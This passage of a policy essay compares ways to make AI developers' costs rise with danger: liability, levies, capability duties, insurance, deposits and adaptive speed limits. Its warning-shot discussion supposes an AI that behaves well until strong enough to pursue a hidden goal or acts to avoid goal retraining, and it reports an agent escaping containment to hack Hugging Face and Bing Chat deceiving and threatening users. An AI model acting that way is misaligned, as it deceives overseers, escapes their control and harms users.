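Even cooperative models are getting harder to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. If both trends continue, tests will be least reliable for the most capable models, and a developer's costs could stay low because its model was good at looking harmless. One response is to apply the duty unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Opus 4. This is safer, but it raises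 the developer's costs when the danger is uncertain as well as when it is proven.

### The duty in the three worlds

Suppose the developer in the three-worlds example reaches the weapons threshold at the start of year two. The safeguards cost $200 million a year from then on, and the developer can install them without delaying any release. The table leaves out the cost of the tests and assumes that the safeguards do not change the harm.

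| | External harm over five years | Spent on safeguards before year four | Spent on safeguards over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| World B | $10 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| World C | $500.06 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |

The developer pays $0.8 billion in each world because its models are equally capable in all three. That is eight times the harm in World A and less than 0.2% of the harm in World C.

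In World C, however, the developer has to act two years before the catastrophe. Strict liability would have collected only $60 million by then, and none of it would have had to go to safeguards. The developer could also afford the duty. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its sales.

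Whether the safeguards are worth $0.8 billion depends on how likely World C is. If they had a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe, they would save an expected $50 billion in that world. The worried person, who gives World C a 20% chance, would value them at $10 billion. The sceptic, who gives it a 0.1% chance, would value them at $50 million and find them far too expensive. The two could agree to wait for the test result but still disagree about what the developer should then have to do.

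A capability trigger can also miss harm from models that never reach the threshold. The $2 billion of harm a year in World B might come from fraud involving fairly ordinary models that could not help anyone make a weapon. The developer would then pay only for the tests, however much the victims lost.

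## Checking whether the cost arrives in time

A capability test can raise a developer's costs before anyone gets hurt. Damages and taxes on measured harm raise them only after the harm occurs. That may be too late if the harm appears long after the decision that caused it, grows faster than courts and auditors can count it, or comes all at once with no smaller incident first.

### Harm that takes decades to appear

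Asbestos is probably the best-documented case of late harm. Its fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after someone breathes them in. In 1898 a British factory inspector described the dust's effects on workers. In 1935 the president of one American asbestos company wrote to the lawyer of another, Johns-Manville, that the less said about asbestos, the better. American consumption did not peak until 1973.

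That year a federal appeals court upheld a landmark award in the case of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who started handling asbestos in 1936. He had sued in 1969 and died before the trial. The 1935 letter surfaced only in 1977. After that, claims came faster than many companies could pay them. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and by 1995 the trust that compensated its victims was paying 10% of the value of each claim. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, counted about 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002. They estimated that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion, of which claimants kept about 42%.

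Time limits on claims make it harder to charge companies for harm that appears late. A statute of limitations gives people a few years to sue, and if that period starts at exposure, it can end before the victim falls ill. Many American states therefore start the period when the victim discovers the illness. New York made that change only in 1986, when it also gave people with expired asbestos claims one more year to sue. Some states also have a statute of repose, which bars claims a fixed number of years after a product's sale, even if the product hasn't hurt anyone yet. The European Union's revised product liability directive generally ends a producer's liability after ten years, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

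Asbestos stays in the lungs, where a doctor can find it decades later, but evidence of harm from AI may not last as long. If an AI agent hides a flaw in a company's software and thieves exploit it eight years later, the developer may by then have deleted its logs and retired the model. The proposals to make developers keep records for five or six years would not prevent this. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 came to light within weeks, so asbestos may be a poor comparison, though any slow harm from the same models would not have appeared yet.

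A distant bill can still deter a company, though much less than an immediate one. To a company that discounts future costs at 8% a year, a $1 billion payment due in 30 years is equivalent to paying about $99 million today. If the company thinks it has only an even chance of surviving that long, the figure falls to about $50 million. It would then refuse to spend $60 million on a safeguard that was certain to prevent $1 billion of harm. The threat also does little to restrain managers who expect to have left by then or who don't believe the harm will occur.

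### Harm that outgrows the bill

A much shorter delay can matter just as much if harm is growing quickly. Suppose harm doubles every D years, and what developers pay today reflects the harm of L years ago. Harm has doubled L/D times since then, so developers pay

share of current harm = 2^(−L/D).

The table shows the share for three signals and three rates of growth.

| Signal | Lag | Harm doubles every two years | Harm doubles every year | Harm doubles every six months |
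|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Four years | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Yearly index | One year | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Quarterly index | Three months | 92% | 84% | 71% |

If harm doubles every year, a lawsuit that takes four years charges developers for one sixteenth of the current harm. Averaging adds to the delay, because the average of the last three years' harm would be only 42% of the current rate, even if the auditor published it immediately.

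The shortfall means something different for a lawsuit than for a tax, because a developer that loses in court eventually pays for this year's harm in full, if it can. A developer that looks ahead therefore has a reason to be careful now. But the unpaid claims accumulate. If harm is $1 billion in the first year and doubles every year, it reaches $16 billion in the fifth. That year the developer pays $1 billion for the first year's harm and still has $30 billion of later harm to pay for. A company worth $20 billion would already be judgment-proof, even though it had never paid more than $1 billion in a year.

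When a tax rate follows an index, the shortfall can be permanent, because developers pay tax on today's sales at a rate based on last year's harm and the government never collects the difference. A legislature could compensate by multiplying the rate by 2^(L/D), where L is the lag and D is the time harm takes to double. With a one-year lag and yearly doubling, this would double the rate. But if harm were actually doubling every six months, developers would still pay only half of what they should, and if it had stopped growing, they would pay twice what they should. The multiplier therefore brings back an assumption about danger, because it depends on a forecast of how fast harm will grow.

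Counting harm faster is safer than forecasting it, and some incidents are already recorded quickly. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is dated 25 July, 12 days after the break-in ended. An auditor would need much longer to verify and value the losses.

Nobody has measured D for AI's external harm, though capability is easier to measure. METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its 2026 study of Anthropic found that the company's models had since improved nearly twice as fast as before, on a different measure. Neither result shows how fast harm grows, which also depends on how many people use a model, what they use it for and how well potential victims defend themselves. If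 harm did double every seven months, a yearly index would charge developers for about 30% of it and a four-year lawsuit would charge them for less than 1%.

Institutions can also be slow to respond to a signal they already have. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes two exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025. Participants had to deal with a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The institute concluded that existing ways of monitoring and responding lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

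### Will there be warning shots?

A faster index can't help if harm stays low until one enormous event, as in World C. A charge on harm reflects the danger in time only if smaller accidents come first. Weil accepts that liability works badly for uninsurable risks without warning shots, because the punitive damages he proposes apply only after a near miss.

In the AXRP interview, he argues that developers only need to expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller harm, with damages they could pay, before it caused a catastrophe. He thinks they would then work so hard to avoid the smaller harm, even without having suffered a near miss, that courts might never have to award damages. But this works only if developers expect that harm, so the optimism that makes a developer careless could also make the threat of damages ineffective.

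In the pessimistic case, an AI system has a goal that its developers would stop it from achieving. If it can judge its chances, it has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, so people may never see a serious attempt fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that people may not recognise the warnings they do get. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that the cause is mercury.

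The blogger titotal (2024) takes the opposite view in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video game player famous for charging into a fight before his team was ready. Discussions of AI catastrophe usually focus on the best system anyone could build, but many worse ones will exist before and alongside it. Some will be badly trained or bad at judging their chances, and these are likely to attack too early and fail.

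Weil suggests two more reasons to expect failed attempts. A system might care only about a narrow goal, such as finishing a clinical trial, and not mind getting caught afterward. Another might expect its developers to change its goals by retraining it, and so make an attempt that will probably fail rather than lose the chance to try. He also points out that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different version of it might. But he admits he doesn't know how common near misses will be, and that some kinds of failure may happen without any.

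The Hugging Face break-in gives titotal's side some support, since OpenAI's models did something alarming and humans found out before it caused great harm. But the models were not trying to take over anything. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the agent broke in because it was pursuing a high score on a security test too aggressively. It had no reason to wait for a better moment, so its failure to stay hidden is weak evidence about a system that has one.

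A warning shot must also change what developers do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts the winner and the loser equally. In that model, learning that a disaster would be worse than expected does not slow the race.

Suppose two companies are racing for a prize of $50 billion. The winner has a 90% chance of collecting the prize and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each company $100 billion. A company expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35 billion if it wins and to lose $10 billion if its rival wins, so winning is better by $45 billion. Now a warning shot convinces both companies that the disaster would cost each of them $200 billion. A company then expects to gain $25 billion if it wins and to lose $20 billion if its rival wins. The difference is still $45 billion, so the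 warning shot hasn't reduced the incentive to win.

If each company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning shot can speed up the race, because each becomes more anxious to keep the other from winning. A warning shot would slow the race if it led governments to impose liability, since only the company responsible for the disaster would then have to pay for it. The model leaves out that frightened companies might agree to slow down together. Still, it gives a good reason to pass a liability or tax law before the warning shot, so that the developer's costs then change without a new political decision.

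### Why quiet years prove little

If no warning shots come, people may conclude that the technology is safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its nine successful flights contributed to the neglect of safety warnings before its tenth launch, in 1986, when it broke apart.

Challenger's nine successful flights before the accident gave little reason for reassurance. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Engineers tended to give the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Nine successes in a row had a 91% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 100, and a 99.99% chance if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally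 likely should therefore have given the managers' figure a probability of only 52% after the nine flights.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show how regulation can fail with this kind of evidence. They look for the pattern of learning that would do society the most damage under a badly designed rule. In a wide range of cases, it is one in which the firm either gets bad news or hears nothing. The longer the firm hears nothing, the more optimistic it becomes, by just enough to keep it going. It is reasoning correctly from its evidence, but it would bear too little of the harm from a disaster to stop when society would want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme.

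### A hard limit for a firm that knows more

In the 2024 model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. A firm decides how far to scale it up, which could mean how large an AI model it trains or how widely it releases one. The scaling can't be reversed. The firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of the danger, but the firm learns more privately over time. Whatever it learns, it wants at least as much development as society does, perhaps because outsiders bear much of the harm. The regulator doesn't know whether the firm will learn anything, what it will learn, or how fast.

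The regulator can set any schedule of taxes or subsidies that depends on the scale at which the firm stops. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each schedule by how well society does under the worst possible pattern of learning. They prove that a very simple schedule gives the best result on this test: a fixed entry fee, no further tax as the firm scales up, and a hard limit. The limit L and the fee are

L = the scale l that maximises [U(l) − U(0)] + V(l)

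fee = U(L) − U(0)

where U(l) and V(l) are the payoffs that the firm and society expect from scale l, given what both believe at the start.

Here is an invented example. If the technology is beneficial, each unit of scale is worth $1 billion to the firm and to society. If it is harmful, each unit costs the firm $1 billion, and society loses that amount plus external harm equal to the square of the scale, in billions of dollars. The external harm would be $1 billion at scale 1 and $100 billion at scale 10. Everyone starts out 80% sure that the technology is beneficial. The firm then expects to gain $0.6 billion from every unit, so it never wants to stop. Society expects

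0.6 × l − 0.2 × l²

which is highest at scale 1.5. At scale 10 the firm expects to gain $6 billion and society expects to lose $14 billion.

A constant tax per unit can't fix this. At $0.5 billion, the firm would still never stop, and at $0.7 billion, it would never start. The formula gives a limit of 3 and a fee of $1.8 billion if the regulator values a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar of harm avoided. If the regulator cares little about revenue, the limit falls towards 1.5.

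The firm pays no tax for scaling up below the limit because its choice to stop is valuable information. Since the firm favors the technology more than society does, anything that persuades it to stop should persuade society too. A tax on each step would make that choice less informative, because the firm might stop to save tax even when it had good reason to think the technology was safe.

The hard limit is there to restrain a firm that is only slightly optimistic. If new information lowers the firm's confidence to 60%, it still expects to gain from every unit and carries on, while society would want it to stop at scale 0.25. A firm whose confidence has risen to 90% also carries on, and society would be happy for it to reach scale 4. The regulator can't tell these firms apart by asking them, because both would claim to be confident. The limit therefore sometimes blocks a beneficial technology,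 which Koh and Sanguanmoo accept in exchange for protection against the worst case. They also find that a tax can give some of the same protection if it rises steeply enough with scale.

The model mostly leaves out liability because the regulator may learn the truth too late for damages to have much effect, and because firms can't pay unlimited amounts. In an extension that includes damages, they align the firm's interests with society's only until they reach the most the firm can pay. That limit can make a very large gamble more attractive to the firm than a moderate one. If the firm in the example can pay up to $100 billion for external harm, damages work as intended up to scale 10. But if it could reach scale 35, it would expect to gain $1 billion by doing so and only $0.45 billion by stopping at 1.5, because it would pay nothing for harm beyond the first $100 billion. At scale 35, society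 would expect to lose $224 billion.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

A fixed limit does not respond to what the regulator learns later. The 2024 paper already shows that the regulator should loosen or tighten the limit as its own beliefs change. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add time to the model, so that people can learn both by doing, as the firm scales up, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. Scaling up may expose society to irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

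Some effects appear only at large scale and after a long time. With asbestos, for example, neither a short trial with many workers nor a long one with very few would have revealed much about mesothelioma.

An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's scale at each date. The cap never falls, because the technology can't shrink, but it may stay constant while the evidence is unfavorable. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows and taking into account what it expects to learn.

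Expected learning can make the cap much stricter at first. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier example now apply to each of two years, with no discounting. If nobody will learn anything, the best cap is 1.5 in both years. But suppose a study will reveal the truth at the start of the second year. If the answer is bad, society will be stuck for another year with whatever scale the firm has reached. Over both years, society's expected payoff from the first year's scale is

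(0.6 × l − 0.2 × l²) − 0.2 × (l + l²) = 0.4 × l − 0.4 × l²

which is highest at 0.5. The regulator should therefore set the first cap at a third of its usual level. If the study is reassuring, it can then let the firm expand freely, and if not, it can keep the cap at 0.5.

The first theorem in the 2026 paper is that the adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however far its interests differ from society's within the model's limits. The proof starts with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. In that case, no rule can do better than having the regulator choose the scale itself, and the speed limit does equally well. The harder step is to show that a better-informed firm can't make things worse. It can't exceed the cap, and it goes slower only because it has learned something or expects to. Since the firm has less to fear from harm than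 society does, society also gains from its caution.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has another rule to switch to that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Many rules fail this test because the firm might change its behaviour to influence the next rule, events might rule out the danger that justified a charge, or the regulator might lose its reason to enforce a threat once the technology had grown. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if scale comes in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. Other rules with charges or rewards below the cap may offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better to flatten them.

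In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo add another benefit of waiting, which is that a dangerous technology may become safer once researchers have had time to develop safeguards and governments to write laws. The same kind of rule is still best, as long as the regulator accounts for this when setting the cap.

### What the speed limit takes for granted

The theorems strongly support limiting how fast developers scale up when they know more than the regulator, but they do not show how strict the limit should be. In the one-year example, a regulator who is 99% sure that the technology is beneficial would set the cap at 49, and one who is 60% sure would set it at 0.25. The model assumes that the firm and the regulator start with the same beliefs, so sceptics and worried people have to settle their dispute before the rule can begin, after which the cap changes with the evidence.

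Time-consistency has a similar limitation. It protects a rule only from a regulator that keeps the same goals and interprets evidence the same way. A new government that thought AI much safer, or cared more about growth, could still raise the cap.

The model also has only one firm. If there were several, a cap in one country might let developers elsewhere take the lead. The model assumes that the regulator can observe scale and that scale is what makes the technology dangerous. For AI, the obvious measure of scale is the computing power used in training, but basing a limit on it has the same weaknesses as basing a tax on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

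They also argue that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. What people have learned is a good reason, but the absence of disasters is the kind of evidence that misleads the firm in their 2024 paper.

### When waiting for evidence prevents its collection

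Every regulatory instrument that responds to evidence depends on someone producing that evidence. Casper and his co-authors object to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy that demand strong proof before any regulation. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and his co-authors agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard of proof makes evidence harder to collect.

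One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes deceived and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could not learn from the failure. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many depend on funding from the companies that regulation would affect. Tobacco companies exploited similar conditions for decades. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

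Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use models after release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

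This is a persuasive answer to people who would wait for evidence before requiring anything, but a less complete answer to developers who complain about cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which seems fair for a form with a few facts about a model. Independent assessments and continuous monitoring cost more. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised many of these measures, and that most substantive rules would still be much more burdensome. Some developers also fear that the information will lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, the evidence will have persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

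Tying a developer's costs to evidence of danger makes the problem worse, because each danger the developer records may then cost it money. Lawyers already warn companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in court. Casper and colleagues would require developers to keep records and let courts compare them with other developers' records, so that sparse records would count against a company.

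An adaptive speed limit would change part of this incentive. A developer that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to give the regulator evidence of safety and would gain nothing by leaving everyone uncertain. It would still want to hide evidence of danger, so the regulator would need the incident reports and independent assessments before it could trust the developer's safety evidence.

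## Comparing and combining the instruments

An adaptive speed limit depends on other rules for its evidence, and the other instruments also have gaps. The table shows how many billions of dollars each instrument would cost the developer in the three-worlds example if courts and auditors found all the harm.

| | World A | World B | World C | World C, before the event | What someone has to estimate |
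|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External harm | 0.1 | 10 | 500.06 | 0.06 | |
| Strict liability | 0.1 | 10 | about 100 | 0.06 | Harm, after it occurs |
| Fixed levy, sceptic's rate | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.65 | Expected harm, in advance |
| Fixed levy, worried person's rate | 103 | 103 | 103 | 62 | Expected harm, in advance |
| Levy equal to last year's harm | 0.08 | 8 | about 100 | 0.06 | Last year's harm, including harm nobody reported |
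| Capability duty | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | What the model can do, and which safeguards are worth requiring |

Only strict liability and the levy on last year's harm cost more in World B than in World A, and both collect almost nothing in World C until the catastrophe. The fixed levies and the capability duty start earlier, but they cost the same in all three worlds.

None of the instruments costs more in World C than in World A before year four. Better drafting would not change this, because until then the harm and the models' capabilities are the same in the two worlds. A developer will pay a substantial sum before a catastrophe only if someone has estimated that one is possible or has chosen a proxy for the danger, such as a test result.

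Combining instruments can make developers pay something early without charging them the full cost of a catastrophe that may never happen, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

### Insurance that rises with capability

Weil combines strict liability with a capability trigger. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarizes his plan as strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and insurance requirements that scale with dangerous capabilities. As he explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a developer would need liability insurance both to train an advanced system and to release it. The cover required for training would depend on the capabilities the regulator expected, and the cover required for release would depend on the capabilities measured in tests. The developer could go ahead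 only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford.

Weil told AXRP that the regulator would set the amount of cover at the worst harm it thought the system could do, and the insurer would set the premium. The sceptic gives the catastrophe in World C a 0.1% chance and the worried person gives it 20%, so the worried person's idea of the right premium is 200 times the sceptic's. But both accept that a $500 billion event could happen, so they might agree on how much cover the regulator should require.

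American regulators already set cover in a similar way for space launches. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each launch. For harm to outsiders, this is the largest loss with a probability of at least one in ten million. By that standard, both the sceptic and the worried person would require $500 billion of cover. With a 1% threshold, the worried person would still require $500 billion, but the sceptic would require only enough to cover the $10 billion of harm in World B.

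Assumed danger therefore also enters the calculation through the choice of threshold. SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA, recommends changing the threshold to one in a million, which would exclude more of the rarest accidents. SpARC would keep the value of each casualty at $3 million. The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page warns that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss.

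Small nuclear reactors have a simpler rule. The Code of Federal Regulations requires their owners to hold $185 of cover for each kilowatt of thermal power, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the population nearby. A reactor of 100,000 thermal kilowatts needs $18.5 million of cover in an empty area and $37 million in a crowded one. An AI version could set a base amount for each tier of capability and multiply it by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. Developers could easily predict the cover they would need, but someone would still have to choose the base amounts.

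In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) leaves most of the remaining work to insurers. They would look at the computing power used in training, test results and scale of deployment, and charge more if these left them unsure. Each policy would run for a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or found capabilities beyond those already tested. A developer's costs could therefore rise before anyone was hurt.

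He prefers this to the private auditors that some legislators want to license. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. Developers would typically choose and pay them, as issuers of securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenient auditors would therefore win business, whereas an insurer that is too lenient has to pay claims.

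Weil also argues that the government would need no expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual rules. This understates the regulator's job. Two years earlier, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepted that regulators would have to estimate the maximum harm each system was likely to cause, which would probably require better methods of testing models and analysing risk.

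### What the cover would cost

Trout reports, from conversations with insurers, that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover for about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to sell AI cover much beyond $500 million.

Suppose the developer in the three-worlds example must hold $300 million of cover in year one, at a rate of 8%. At the start of year two, its model reaches the weapons threshold and the requirement rises to $10 billion. No ordinary insurer will sell that much cover, so a mutual owned by the leading developers provides it at 10%. The basic premium is $24 million in the first year and $1 billion a year afterwards. From year two, the mutual also charges for the previous year's harm, plus 30% for its own costs. Apart from Trout's range of rates, these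 terms are invented.

| | External harm over five years | Developer pays over five years | Developer pays before year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | $0.1 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| World B | $10 billion | $16.1 billion | $8.9 billion |
| World C | $500.06 billion | about $103 billion | $2.1 billion |

In World B, the developer pays its first premium and the $1.7 billion of first-year harm that its policy does not cover. It then pays premiums of $3.6 billion a year.

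In World C, the developer pays about 35 times as much before the catastrophe as it would under strict liability alone, but its payments match the harm less closely. In World A it pays about 40 times the harm it does, and in World B it pays only four times as much as in World A, although the harm is 100 times as great. The mutual's estimate of the danger accounts for most of the premium in a quiet year.

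The safeguards in the capability duty would cost $200 million a year, and they would pay for themselves if the mutual cut its rate from 10% to 8% because of them. No regulator would have to decide which safeguards to require.

Trout notes that mutuals return their surpluses to policyholders, so in World A the developer might get much of its $4.1 billion back. In World C the policy would increase the victims' compensation for the catastrophe only from $100 billion to about $110 billion.

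### If nobody will sell the cover

In his 2026 article, Weil is not worried about developers that can't afford the premium. If a company has to slow down or change direction for that reason, he writes, "that is the system working". This is a good answer when the premium reflects the risk, but not when insurers refuse to quote a price. Trout, who also favours compulsory insurance, thinks halting AI development because nobody sells it would be a pyrrhic victory.

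He would require at least $2 billion of cover and encourage developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the state would force insurers to provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which several insurers share a risk that none of them wants. He expects the pool to charge substantially more than a mutual, which would give developers a reason to form one.

Under the launch rules, the FAA can instead require at most $500 million of insurance for harm to outsiders, or the most the world market sells at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. The federal government takes on covered claims above that amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars.

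A cap like this shares a weakness with the nuclear scheme, which is that the required cover depends on how much insurance is available rather than on how great the danger is. InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability* reproduces a rule that raised the required cover for large reactors from $375 million to $450 million because insurers could offer more cover.

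Insurers might also become willing to sell policies for less. The LessWrong response to Hanson, *Foom Liability*, describes a hoped-for scenario, given a 10% chance, in which insurers first want more than $10 billion for a policy, sell one for $5 billion a year later, and sell several for $3 billion six months after that. In another scenario, which the writer gives a 55% chance, safety researchers gain one to five years, but it becomes more likely that more reckless developers will build artificial general intelligence.

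Weil accepts that, in the largest disasters, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the claims would bankrupt it. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep some public oversight for the risks that premiums leave out. He also suggests shared liability among developers and a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, which limits total payouts to $100 billion a year.

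The more near misses there are per catastrophe, the larger the catastrophe his punitive damages could cover. If a developer can insure for $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, courts could charge in full for catastrophes of up to $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion. Covering the event in World C would require 50 near misses per catastrophe.

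Weil adds that precautions against insurable harm, such as better containment and protection against theft, largely prevent catastrophes too. That seems right for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It is more doubtful for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave successfully, because insurers would have few claims to learn from.

### Liability beneath a speed limit

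The speed limit proposed by Koh and Sanguanmoo imposes no charge below the cap, so that a firm's decision to stop early stays informative. Damages would make that decision less informative, but by much less than a levy on each step would, because a firm with good evidence that its technology is safe expects to pay almost nothing in damages and so still has a reason to continue.

The cap, in turn, prevents the gamble that liability encourages. In the earlier one-year example, damages worked as intended up to scale 10, but the firm expected to do better by jumping to scale 35. A cap of 10 would prevent that jump. Below the cap, a firm that shared the regulator's beliefs would choose a scale of 1.5, which is also best for society, and a firm with more favorable information could choose a larger scale.

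A cap of 10 is much looser than the 1.5 a regulator would set without relying on liability, so it suits only a regulator that trusts the firm's judgment. If the firm goes to 10 out of overconfidence, society should expect to lose $14 billion. A firm could also be too cautious. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee applies to firms that have less to fear from harm, relative to what they gain, than society does. A firm that faced punitive damages, or that captured only a little of its product's benefit, might fall outside that group.

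Their model has one firm, and a race between firms creates another problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends combining liability with a rule that makes the winner share its prize. In the earlier example of a race, winning was worth $45 billion more than losing. If the company responsible for a disaster had to pay others $100 billion, the 10% risk of disaster would cut that advantage by $10 billion. Making the winner give its rival about 39% of the prize would remove the remaining $35 billion, whereas without liability the winner would have to give up half.

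### A low levy with a deposit

A tax can start quickly because the authorities that would enforce it already exist, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues. A refundable deposit would take longer to set up because it needs an auditor who can measure harm. A legislature could therefore begin with a tax at the sceptic's rate and add the deposit once the auditor was ready.

Suppose a levy of $1.1 billion over five years and a deposit of $20 billion are both in place from the start. The state keeps from the deposit only the harm above what the levy has raised. The developer's final bill is $1.1 billion in World A, $10 billion in World B and $21.1 billion in World C. By the end of year three, the state would hold almost $21 billion, compared with $60 million under strict liability.

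The main drawback is the cost of tying up $20 billion, which came to $5 billion in the earlier example. A cheaper model is the nuclear rules, which require owners of large reactors to show each year that they could pay their share of the cost of an accident at another plant. They can do this with a letter of credit or a surety bond, in which a bank or an insurer promises to pay. If a bank charged an AI developer 1% a year for a $20 billion guarantee, the cost over five years would be $1 billion. The bank would lose heavily if a catastrophe ruined the developer, so it would also have a reason to examine the risk. It might refuse to provide the guarantee, for the same reasons as an insurer.

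### Radical optionality

Governments could also put off heavy rules while they prepare to write good ones. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments are bad at predicting technology but need years to build the staff and legal powers to regulate it. Their example is California's SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than the legislature.

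They would therefore have governments:

- require developers to report on their models and, later, submit to audits
- protect whistleblowers who reveal serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law
- pay for more testing of models
- set voluntary security standards
- hire far more technical experts
- let agencies update definitions

Companies would bear little of the cost. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted.

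Winter and Bullock also want Congress to decide on federal rules before it overrides state ones. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would probably be slow to reverse a mistake. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could use to punish companies it disliked. Critics might reply that any new capacity to regulate will tempt officials to use it too soon. Winter and Bullock accept this risk, but think elected politicians should supervise the regulators rather than keep them weak.

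This strategy would cost the developer almost nothing in all three worlds, so it is not a self-scaling instrument. In World C, the government would have collected no money by year four, but it would have had a better chance of finding a warning absent from the harm figures, perhaps from a whistleblower or a test.

Someone would then have to act on the warning, and if that required a new law, the 27 bills are a bad sign. As a partial solution, Winter and Bullock suggest writing rules that take effect when a specified trigger occurs. A legislature could pass the insurance requirement or the deposit now, to take effect once a model crossed a threshold. The optionality measures would supply the tests, records and staff that such a rule needs.

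### Where the instruments conflict

Some proposals protect a developer from liability if it follows a rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and would protect certified developers from liability when customers misuse their models. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have offered similar protection.

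The shield encourages developers to join a voluntary scheme, but it removes their reason to do more than the scheme requires. A shielded developer would skip the experimental safeguard from the earlier example unless the certifier required it. Weil and Arnold point out that insurance premiums would also stop tracking the risk. Connecticut has chosen a milder version, in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it.

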